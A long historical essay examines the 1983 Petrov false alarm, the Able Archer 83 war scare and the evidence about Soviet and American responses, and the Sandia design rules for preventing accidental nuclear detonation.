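### The night of 26 September

Shortly after midnight a klaxon went off and the system reported a missile launch from the United States. Four more reports followed. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

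Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was that it showed only five missiles, and he understood that the United States would begin a war only with a massive attack. He also distrusted the new satellites. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of a launch before reporting.

The blank radar screens can't have helped Petrov judge the alarm false at first, although some accounts list them among his reasons. A missile from Montana would have flown for about 15 minutes before any Soviet radar could detect it, so the screens would have been blank until then even in a real attack and could confirm his judgement only later. In 2013 Petrov told an interviewer that he had never been sure at the time.

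Petrov was in a harder position than the NORAD officers in November 1979 because his false report came from the sensors. He had to rely on his expectation that an American attack would be massive. The same reasoning would have misled him at NORAD, where the simulated attack was massive.

### The investigation and the repair

The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, appointed a commission under Valentin Varennikov, first deputy chief of the General Staff. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile- and space-defence troops, was in the room when Varennikov reported. In recollections translated for the US government in JPRS's *Central Eurasia Military Affairs* (1993), Votintsev said that Ustinov accepted the report without questions, comments or "organizational conclusions", a Soviet phrase for sackings and demotions. A semi-official Russian history, which Podvig cites on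 the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), mentions a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer. Both accounts may be right if they describe different meetings.

Petrov remembered the investigation less kindly. He said Votintsev first praised him and promised a reward, but he then got a reprimand for not recording the alarm in the duty log. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat because the hardware had gone into service too soon, and that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for it. In the end he got neither reward nor punishment. He left the military in 1984 and went to work at the institute that had developed the warning system, which is hard to reconcile with the common story that the authorities disgraced him.

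The next year, according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a backup satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so a reflection that dazzled one satellite would miss the other. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. The timing fits the theory about clouds, but no published order connects the backup satellite with the alarm. Because the satellite was in place so soon, it was probably already under construction when the alarm occurred.

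### Who could have acted in 1983?

The people who knew about the alarm could order repairs, but they were also responsible for the system that had failed. No Soviet newspaper could report the alarm, no legislature could hold hearings on it, and no independent group could take it up. Petrov did not even tell his wife for ten years.

Western governments don't seem to have known about the alarm either. Press reports had allowed Brezhnev to complain to Carter about NORAD's error, but Ronald Reagan had no such reports about the Soviet alarm. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had also never tried to explain its launch procedures to the Americans, so they could not have judged what safeguards would stop a false alarm from leading to a launch.

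Telling Washington might not have made anyone safer. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. News of a faulty warning system might have led to talks about sharing data or persuaded more Americans that the Soviet military was reckless.

### From *Pravda* to the film festivals

Votintsev's own job had been secret. He recalled that an American magazine had printed a chart of the Soviet high command with accurate names and ranks, but only a question mark beside his name. He retired in 1986, and on 10 December 1992 *Pravda* published a long interview with him under the heading "Conversation With a Former Incognito". JPRS issued the English translation on 31 March 1993.

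Votintsev spent much of the interview on the systems his troops had built and his fear that the warning network would fall apart, since many of its radars now stood in newly independent countries. He described the false alarm in one paragraph, to illustrate why experience mattered rather than to expose a scandal, and called Petrov "a real professional". When the interviewer asked whether peace had hung by a thread, he answered, "This is not quite right," explaining that the radars would have had to confirm an attack. He still considered the incident extremely serious.

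The man who disclosed the alarm also denied that it had nearly caused a war. Reporters could easily have missed a paragraph like that, and most seem to have. Later accounts often credit Votintsev's memoirs and date the disclosure to 1998, almost six years too late.

The story spread once Petrov told it himself. The BBC interviewed him in October 1998, and the Washington Post published David Hoffman's account on 10 February 1999, under a headline quoting Petrov's "funny feeling" in his gut. Sweeney (2022) still cited the Post 23 years later in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, an anniversary article for the Miami Herald. Petrov's account made a much better story than Votintsev's description of a technical fault caught by a competent officer, because Petrov could describe what it was like to make the decision.

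Petrov's recognition came mostly from abroad. The Association of World Citizens, a San Francisco group, gave him an award in May 2004 and another at the United Nations in January 2006. He received the German Media Award in February 2012 and the Dresden Peace Prize a year later. Sources disagree on whether a Danish film about him, *The Man Who Saved the World*, was first shown in April 2013 or October 2014. Campaigners against nuclear risk also adopted the story, as in NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, which shares the film's title. Petrov died on 19 May 2017, but his death went unmarked until September, according to GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017).

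### What the evidence consists of

Nobody has published a Soviet counterpart to Parker Jones's memo on Goldsboro or Harold Brown's memos on NORAD. The documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents is "virtually nonexistent", Podvig writes, and historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Varennikov's report would settle a good deal, but it has not come to light. The two main witnesses disagree on several points:

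| Point | Votintsev in 1992 | Petrov, from 1998 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 1983 | 26 September 1983 | A semi-official history also gives July |
| Size of the reported attack | "Massive" | Five missiles | None |
| What Petrov did | Stopped the false report from going further | Told his superiors it was false | Podvig thinks the alarm may have gone up automatically |
| Cause | Onboard computer failed as the satellite passed from sunlight into shade | Flawed equipment, rushed into service | Forden and colleagues suggest reflected sunlight |
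| Aftermath | Minister accepted the report without action | Praise, then a reprimand | "Stern conversation" with the chief designer |

The word "massive" is the hardest of these differences to reconcile, since Petrov disbelieved the alarm mainly because the attack was so small. Podvig lists "a massive launch" as one of the threat levels the system could display, so Votintsev may have been recalling the computer's label for five missiles. The July date is probably a mistake, because the reflected-sunlight explanation would work only near an equinox. The semi-official history may have just repeated that date.

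Votintsev and Petrov agree on the main facts. The satellites gave a false alarm, Petrov was on duty and recognised it, and a high-level investigation followed. Votintsev was defending the troops he had commanded, while Petrov had a grievance against the investigators. Because their interests differed, their agreement is good evidence that the incident happened much as they said.

Other Soviet alarms are less well known. The same history apparently mentions an accident with a training tape in the 1970s, the kind of mistake that reporters wrongly blamed for NORAD's alarm of November 1979. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known, but this is difficult to check because so few documents are available.

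### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

The claim that Petrov saved the world assumes that the Soviet Union would have fired its missiles as soon as its warning system reported an attack. Podvig argues that it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. On his account, a launch required several further steps:

1. The alarm passes from the satellite centre through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff.
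2. The duty officer there sets up a call between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. They may issue a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but is not itself an order to launch.
4. The General Staff waits for sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to order a launch.

Five imaginary missiles would have caused no explosions, so the process would have stopped at the fourth step.

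Podvig's account relies on books and interviews, including some with former insiders, rather than on operational orders from 1983. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book he edited, describes a faster procedure, in which the leaders could order a launch once radars had confirmed the satellites' report. The difference hardly matters for this alarm, because the radars would not have confirmed the false report. Votintsev made the same point in 1992. Russia's mission to the United Nations repeated it when Petrov received his award in 2006, though it had an obvious interest in making Russian forces look safe.

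Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, disagreed. He thought that Soviet leaders, if told of an attack and given only a couple of minutes, would have retaliated, and he described the whole Soviet system as on a hair trigger. Soviet documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that some senior officials feared a Western first strike that autumn, and frightened leaders may not follow procedure. Podvig himself accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. But Blair's scenario, though possible, seems unlikely, because the leaders would have had to abandon their usual strategy on the basis of new and unproven satellites, without waiting a few more minutes for the radars.

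Podvig goes too far the other way when he writes, for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, that officers higher up would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. He counts at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's command. But these were not independent safeguards, because until the radars could detect anything, officers at each level would have been judging largely the same satellite data. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, they would also have had confirmation from the centre responsible for checking it.

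A confirmed alarm would therefore most plausibly have led to a preliminary command, which Podvig says the leaders could issue fairly readily. The false report would have moved Soviet forces a step closer to launch during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Nobody knows whether American intelligence would have noticed or how Washington would have reacted. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have averted a war. Podvig thinks he fully deserves the praise for his decision, which he made without knowing what his superiors would do if he was wrong.

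## Was Able Archer 83 a near-miss, and did it change policy in secret?

Six weeks after the alarm that Petrov judged false, NATO officers in Western Europe held an exercise, Able Archer 83, to rehearse how they would release nuclear weapons in a war. Nothing malfunctioned, and no warning system reported an attack. If it was a near-miss, the danger was that Soviet officers or leaders might have mistaken the exercise for preparations for a real attack. Parts of the Soviet air force went on an unusual alert at the time, and some units apparently prepared nuclear weapons. The evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack is much weaker.

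### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchanged messages about forces that mostly stayed where they were. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series that moved real troops. In 1983 the series included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence, according to the National Security Archive collection *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, complains in a letter on the blog Unredacted that many writers confuse the series with the exercise. This confusion makes Able Archer look more threatening than it was.

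The historian Simon Miles is the best-known sceptic about the episode. His 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, describes the exercise's scenario. Soviet proxies fight American ones in the Middle East, the Soviet Union invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November its army crosses into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO replies with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these fail to stop the advance, NATO launches an all-out attack.

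NATO had rehearsed similar wars before, but British officials listed several new features in a March 1984 report quoted by the National Security Archive. NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun with forces already at General Alert, the highest stage. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. To an eavesdropper, this would have looked more like the approach of a real war. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

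The most senior leaders did not take part in Able Archer 83. Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1989 that the White House had kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff away to show that the exercise was only a rehearsal. Miles checked British prime minister Margaret Thatcher's engagement diary and found her busy with ordinary meetings, including two days in Bonn, although some accounts say she took part in the exercise.

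### RYaN, the search for signs of attack

Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs that the West was about to strike, through a programme called RYaN (from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack"). Soviet military leaders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and by the early 1980s they were also worried about the new Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to station in West Germany. Soviet officials claimed these missiles could reach Moscow.

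In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent some of its foreign posts a list of signs to watch for. Those it eventually considered included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums packing away their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. A computer was supposed to weigh the results. An American review later described a Soviet model that used 40,000 military, political and economic factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power.

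KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Headquarters could then treat their reports as confirming its fears and ask for more, in what the American review called a "self-reinforcing cycle".

Miles argues that RYaN could not have produced a war scare in 1983 because it was still a research project. The KGB ran it from a research institute and did not settle on its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN were still to come. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, considered RYaN a waste of time.

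This is persuasive about the computer, but less so about the officers abroad, who had their instructions by February and did not need a finished computer to send alarming telegrams. The evidence on RYaN does not settle whether anyone in Moscow acted on those telegrams.

### What the Soviet air forces did

Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, wrote the most detailed account of the Soviet response. He wrote it in January 1989, as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The State Department's *Editorial Note*, an appendix to a volume of its official history of American foreign policy, reproduces the text.

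On 5 November 1983 Perroots read a National Security Agency intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order covered the whole force, it applied to at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked permission to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before.

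Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that this was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the alert level of his own forces. Perroots thought there was too little evidence to do so, and the alert level stayed the same.

On 2 December, three weeks after the exercise ended, Perroots learned from a second intercept report that the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The head of the Soviet air forces had given the order. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

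Jones and colleagues give further details from the American review. Soviet and allied forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. The Soviet air forces stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years.

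American warning officers missed most of this at the time. The pause in flying ran through a weekend and the holiday for the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November, so it had a possible innocent explanation. They raised a warning only around 9 November, when a photograph showed fully armed fighters at an East German base.

The first Soviet alert began before NATO simulated any nuclear launches, so overhearing a simulated launch order can't have prompted it. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, in a letter reproduced in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), rejects the usual starting date of 2 November. Barrass replied that he uses that date because the Soviet alert began then, and that the nuclear-release part of the exercise started on 7 November. Soviet commanders may have overheard the messages sent before the exercise, or simply have decided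 in advance to be careful.

### What officials made of it

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, reported that Moscow feared an American first strike. Perroots wrote twice that Gordievsky, who is often credited with revealing the danger of Able Archer, had known nothing about the military alert. Gordievsky said that he had never believed there was a real threat of attack, and he suspected that RYaN might be partly a ploy in Soviet internal politics.

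In March 1984 the British ambassador in Washington raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. The department's intelligence staff had prepared a sceptical briefing meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected the Foreign Office of wanting Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles. The ambassador weakened his case by being unclear about the events, and the aide who knew most about them was out of the country.

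American intelligence agencies first addressed the question in a joint estimate that May. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They thought most of the talk of war was propaganda against the new missiles, and that a Soviet government that really feared attack would have alerted more than selected air units. But they admitted that they had inadequate information about how Soviet leaders thought, and had not been able to study in detail how Moscow had assessed NATO's exercises. The State Department then asked for a version to share with NATO allies, and this version left out Able Archer.

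In June, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a memo from his warning staff that took the Soviet fear more seriously. Casey pointed out that some of the Soviet measures were expensive. The army had stopped helping with the harvest, for example, and factories had switched from tractors to tanks. A government only pretending to be afraid would have had less reason to take such measures. But in August the agencies repeated their conclusion from May almost word for word.

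Gordievsky defected in July 1985, and that October a small group of American officials received a fuller report based on his information. Analysts gradually became less dismissive, but it took Perroots's complaint of January 1989 to prompt a proper review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 people. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the Board concluded that the Americans might inadvertently have put their relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

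The Board criticised the 1984 analysts mainly for their method. They had looked for the single most likely explanation and explained away whatever did not fit. They had also apparently assumed that Soviet units they had no information on had not raised their readiness. The Board wanted analysts to assess both how likely each serious explanation was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it.

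An example shows why the second weight matters. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that Soviet fear was real, but dismissing a real fear would do 100 times as much harm as believing a false one. Dismissing the fear would then do 25 times as much expected harm as taking it seriously, even though dismissing it would be right four times out of five.

This criticism is valid even if the analysts of 1984 were right about Soviet leaders. The Board's view that the fear was genuine is less certain. The Board acknowledged that part of its confidence came from information not available in 1984, and the State Department's historians note that this information came mainly from Gordievsky after he defected.

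### How the public found out

Gordievsky's story became public in 1988, in the last chapter of Gordon Brook-Shepherd's *The Storm Birds*, a book about Soviet defectors. Brook-Shepherd wrote, without citing sources, that the Kremlin had "pressed what came close to a panic button". Gordievsky repeated and expanded the story in his own books from 1990, and in 1991 the journalist Don Oberdorfer revealed that the Board had written a report.

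The National Security Archive requested that report in 2004 and obtained it in October 2015, more than 25 years after the Board finished it. Readers then learned that Perroots had written a letter. Unredacted's *General Leonard H. Perroots who Deescalated Risk of Nuclear War* (2017) reported that by early 2017 the DIA could not find its copy, and the CIA maintained that releasing any part of the letter would harm national security. The National Security Archive (2019) announced that it had sued the DIA in February 2019 after learning that its request was 1,133rd in the queue. The DIA eventually told the court that it had lost the letter.

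State Department historians had meanwhile found a copy in the CIA's files, and in February 2021, 32 years after Perroots wrote it, they printed the text in a volume of their official history. In 2022 the volume disappeared from the department's website, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. It came back in January 2025 without the 15 pages on Able Archer. The department said that two courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original document to the National Security Archive. According to the Archive, which published copies of the missing pages that November, the appeals court had said nothing about removing a text already in print.

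The removal shows that the disclosure was not permanent, even though the government had published it. It is not evidence either way about how dangerous the exercise was.

### The case for danger and the case against

Jones argues that the Soviets feared Able Archer might be a disguised attack and were preparing for one. He relies on the alert itself and on the Board's report, which drew on American intelligence files that historians still cannot see. He and his colleagues at the Archive also cite a Soviet General Staff article of February 1984. Its author complained that NATO's recent exercises had been so realistic that "it was difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparation for aggression. Because the article was confidential, it is good evidence of how Soviet officers discussed NATO exercises among themselves. But it covers the whole year's exercises, and a general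 staff has its own reasons for describing the enemy as threatening.

Miles, who builds on earlier work by Mark Kramer, replies that people on the Soviet side knew Able Archer was an exercise. East German military intelligence knew the scenario beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence devoted little more than a page to Able Archer. An officer of the Soviet General Staff recalled that his side monitored NATO's nuclear-release communications and expected to recognise a real order.

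Senior Soviet officials mostly said the same after the Cold War. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered "great tension" in 1983 but nobody who thought a strike was really likely. Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the ruling Politburo, said the exercise had never come to their attention. When the Politburo next met, on 15 November, it discussed domestic business. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was ill and away from the Kremlin, but his bodyguards remembered no emergency visits to his bedside.

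The Politburo's agenda is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meeting took place four days after the exercise ended and any fear could have passed by then. Miles makes a better argument by pointing to the Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down on 1 September. The Politburo met about it the next day, so it could have met just as quickly in November. The retired officials had some reason to make their government look steady, but there are many of them and they held very different jobs.

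The sources are not precise enough to support another of Miles's arguments, which depends on exact timing. He says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. But elsewhere in the same article he dates the nuclear phase from 7 November, as Barrass does, and the Board says Soviet flights were suspended until the 10th.

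Miles also writes that claims of a near-war rest, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky. That is largely true of the popular story of panic in the Kremlin, but American eavesdroppers detected the alert independently, and Gordievsky did not know about it. Miles accepts that some forces raised their readiness and interprets this as ordinary signalling between rivals during a big exercise. He kept to his position in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), an article published a month after Perroots's account.

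The two sides' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Intercepts are good evidence of what air units did but poor evidence of what the Politburo thought. The reverse is true of the Politburo's records and its members' memories. It is quite possible that Soviet commanders armed some aircraft as a precaution without ever expecting to use them, and that the leadership hardly noticed.

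This would still have involved some danger. Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had armed their own aircraft in response. According to Gordievsky, Soviet analysts expected a real attack to begin from an alert stage called State Orange, which NATO was simulating that week. A visible American alert could have persuaded Soviet officers that the exercise was a cover, and led them to take further steps. The CIA officials who replied to Perroots in 1989 thought he had raised no new issue about Soviet strategy, but they took this point seriously, warning that another officer in his position might recommend an alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

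Able Archer therefore counts as a near-miss only in a limited sense. The evidence indicates a Soviet alert that the Americans understood poorly and might have answered with an alert of their own, and nobody can say how far that would have escalated. It does not support the claim that Soviet leaders almost ordered a nuclear strike.

### What Soviet archives would have to show

The most useful document would be the 2 November order that put the air forces on alert. If it gave the holiday or routine practice as the reason, Miles would have a much stronger case. Some missile officers heard at the time that their own alert was because of the holiday. If the order mentioned a possible attack under cover of Able Archer, it would support Jones.

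Historians would then need to know how high in the Soviet leadership the fear reached. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases, but no copy has been found. The intelligence summaries that Andropov and his defence minister received that week would show whether anyone told them an attack was possible. Records of the missile forces would show whether preparations went beyond the aircraft.

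The KGB's archives have never been generally open, so Miles had to rely largely on those of its former allies. He acknowledges that these are an imperfect substitute, partly because the KGB did not always trust the allies or share information with them. Their calm reports are therefore better evidence of views in East Berlin and Prague than in Moscow. Evidence from before the exercise also suggests that Andropov did not expect a deliberate attack. In July 1981, when he was head of the KGB, he told the chief of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". Two years later he warned a visiting American diplomat that war might come through miscalculation.

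### Did the scare change Reagan's mind?

Some historians think Able Archer frightened Reagan and Thatcher into seeking better relations with Moscow. If so, it worked much like a focusing event for a handful of leaders while the public knew nothing about it.

Thatcher's role is only partly documented. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 study by a CIA historian, states that she tried to use the Soviet alert to influence Reagan's thinking. The ambassador's visit in March 1984 is consistent with this, but the State Department brushed him off. Some British officials in the Ministry of Defence doubted that there had been a danger, and Barrass says that the Joint Intelligence Committee's report, still classified when he wrote, was less alarming than the Board's.

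On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer 83, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He and Secretary of State George Shultz had been discussing a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. In January 1984 he gave a speech that many historians treat as the start of a more conciliatory policy. In his memoirs he wrote that he had begun to realise that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike.

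Neither the diary entry nor the passage in the memoirs mentions Able Archer. The order of events is also awkward for the claim that the exercise changed his mind:

| Date | Reagan | What Washington knew of the Soviet alert |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | Calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and in the same speech hopes for the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons | Nothing had happened yet |
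| October 1983 | Writes that *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, left him "greatly depressed" | Nothing had happened yet |
| 18 November 1983 | Writes that the Soviets are "paranoid about being attacked" | Part of it; the full extent became known about a week later |
| January 1984 | Gives his conciliatory speech | More, but a CIA analysis in December had said Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war |
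| June 1984 | Calls the events in Casey's memo "really scary" | The agencies had discounted Soviet fear in May |

The president's daily intelligence briefing did not mention Able Archer or the Soviet response while the exercise was running. Reagan could have heard about part of the alert some other way before he wrote the diary entry, but no document shows that he did. Casey's memo certainly alarmed him, but it reached him five months after the speech, so it cannot explain why he gave it.

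McFarlane rejected the idea that Soviet fear had changed Reagan's policy, according to a CIA memo of December 1988 printed in the State Department appendix. He recalled discussing Gordievsky's reports with Reagan several times in 1983 and 1984, but said Reagan thought the Soviets were either pretending to be afraid or paranoid in a way he could not let bother him. McFarlane said Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and that the January speech was a step in that plan.

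The National Security Archive replies that the diary contradicts McFarlane. It does contradict him on Reagan's attitude. Reagan plainly wanted to reassure the Soviets, and a diary entry from that month is better evidence than an aide's memory five years later. But the diary is much less helpful on what caused that attitude. Soviet officials had been talking loudly of war all year, so Reagan could have concluded that they were frightened without knowing about Able Archer. He was still unsure early in 1984, when he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviets "really fear us" or whether it was all propaganda, according to talking points published by the Archive.

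Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before the exercise, as his March 1983 speech shows. War on the Rocks quotes him telling the Japanese parliament in November 1983 of his dream that such weapons would be "banished from the face of the Earth". At most, the evidence supports the claim that Soviet fear in general, including what Gordievsky reported of it, strengthened a wish Reagan already had.

There is little sign of a secret change in how the United States ran its exercises either. Perroots spent six months urging colleagues to move Able Archer away from the November holiday, and by March 1984 some officials thought it wise to warn Moscow about future nuclear exercises. But in 1990, more than six years after Able Archer, the Board found that the intelligence assessments of the war scare had not led the United States to re-examine actions that the Soviets might interpret as preparations for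 war, and it recommended a review of how the country managed its military exercises.

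## What did the nuclear establishment change after near-misses without public pressure?

During the Cold War, engineers and officers made many changes to nuclear weapons and warning computers, mostly out of public view. Some fixed faults that had appeared at Goldsboro and NORAD, while others followed accidents that the public already knew about. Only about half of the weapons had received the most important change more than twenty years after the Pentagon set the standard it was designed to meet. The war scare of 1983 did little to change American exercises.

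### What Sandia knew before Goldsboro

Sandia's engineers were studying accidental explosions years before the bomber broke up over North Carolina. In 1957 they tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, their basic assumption was that accidental detonations would be acceptable if they killed, on average, about as many Americans each year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman does not endorse this assumption. If natural disasters killed 500 people a year and one bomb would kill 100,000, the rule would permit an accidental nuclear explosion every 200 years.

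Sandia completed a much broader survey in February 1959, apparently drafted by a young physicist named Carl Carlson. According to the National Security Archive, he had to collect accident data from armed services reluctant to provide it. He called the sealed-pit weapon a "new species" and thought the growing number of weapons made an accident more likely. He also feared that someone might mistake an accidental explosion for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

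Carlson put the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million, but the estimate left out human error, which worried him a good deal. He wanted weapons that could withstand sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions", and he favoured a sealed, tamper-proof "wooden" bomb that would give people little reason to handle its critical parts. The Air Force already planned to lock the cockpit arming control. Other proposals included a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm.

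He did not think absolute safety was possible while the military needed weapons ready for use. He recommended that the Pentagon adopt one policy for all the hazards and pass information on every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Archive has not established whether the Pentagon ever set up that reporting channel, and R. N. Brodie's history suggests that the single policy was still unfinished decades later.

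Goldsboro gave engineers new evidence of a danger they had already described, and a reason to hurry with ALT 197, the programme already removing the safing-pin lanyards from Mark 15 and Mark 39 bombs. The change was easy to agree on because General Power of SAC disliked the lanyards too. He wanted a "point of balance" between safety and quick reaction, and removing the lanyards did not force him to trade one for the other.

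### The numerical limits of 1968

The next major change was a standard that designers could check their weapons against by calculation. On 14 March 1968, Carl Walske sent the Atomic Energy Commission a letter with two limits. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which dealt with the commission on the Pentagon's behalf. Wolfgang (2012) quotes both limits in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*.

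Two limits apply to the probability that malfunctioning components cause a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which must come before final arming. In a normal environment, meaning the storage and handling that the weapon should survive in working order, the probability must not exceed one in a billion over each bomb's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per exposure or accident.

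Later summaries differ:

| Version | Normal environment | Abnormal environment |
|---|---|---|
| Walske's letter | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime | 1 in a million per exposure or accident |
| Wolfgang's restatement | The same, for a yield above 4 pounds of TNT | The same, for a yield above 4 pounds of TNT |
| National Security Archive's summary of Brodie | 1 in a million per year for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more | The same |

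The Archive's figure may be an attempt to state what Walske's limits meant for the whole arsenal, though he did not write it himself. For 10,000 weapons, a risk of one in a billion per weapon adds up to one in 100,000 over their lifetime, or one in a million per year if they serve for ten years. In abnormal environments, the annual risk depends on how many weapons have accidents. It would be one in a million with one accident a year and ten in a million with ten.

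The limits apply before the prearm signal arrives, so they do not restrict the chance that a person will send it by mistake or without authority. They also do not limit the scattering of plutonium, although that was the harm done by the two accidents that most directly led to the limits.

People outside the nuclear establishment knew about the accidents at Palomares and Thule. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain. Conventional explosives in some of its four hydrogen bombs went off, and the United States had to remove about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 carrying four bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and cleaning up the ice, snow and water took four months. Foreign governments monitored both operations, and reporters pressed for details. Press officers at Palomares ended up discussing "the thing that is not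 a bomb" after Spain asked the Americans to avoid the nuclear aspect.

Walske wrote less than eight weeks after Thule, but work on the requirements had started earlier. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) dates their development to 1967 and 1968, and a discussion of safety philosophy to 1966 and 1967. Palomares is therefore a likelier starting point than Thule or Goldsboro. Voters did not demand numerical limits, but two embarrassing accidents on allied territory had made safety a diplomatic problem and helped end airborne alert.

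### How strong links and weak links work

Sandia's engineers responded with a set of design rules called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, intended to work even in accidents nobody had thought of. An earlier accident had persuaded them that they could not list every danger in advance. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident while taxiing on an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire. Its weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination the designers had not anticipated.

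Wolfgang explains the rules under three headings:

- **Isolation.** A barrier surrounds the parts that can set off the weapon and keeps out stray energy. An authorised signal can get through only by way of robust switches called strong links.
- **Incompatibility.** The signals that open the strong links must be unlike anything that an accident or ordinary equipment could produce. The arm/safe switch at Goldsboro would have failed this test, because ordinary current from the aircraft's wiring could operate it.
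- **Inoperability.** The weapon cannot fire without a part called the weak link, which fails early and permanently in an accident such as a fire.

In an authorised launch, these parts work in sequence:

1. The missile or aircraft sends signals into the warhead.
2. The signals pass through an ordinary safety switch.
3. They pass through the first strong link and then the second.
4. If the weak link is intact, the weapon can arm and fire.

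Each of the three switches should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening when it should not. If they fail independently, the chance that all three open is at most one in a billion, which meets the limit for normal environments.

Designers assume that the ordinary safety switch will fail in an accident. If a vehicle carrying the weapon hits a power line, for example, the two strong links still block the current. Together they reduce the risk to one in a million, which meets the limit for abnormal environments.

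Fire is harder to protect against, because enough heat will eventually ruin the strong links too. The weak link therefore has to fail well before they do. Wolfgang compares this to a race to melt between a steel lock and an ice cream bar. Once the weak link has failed, the weapon cannot fire, so it no longer matters whether the strong links hold. Designers have to show that the weak link fails first in every type of weapon.

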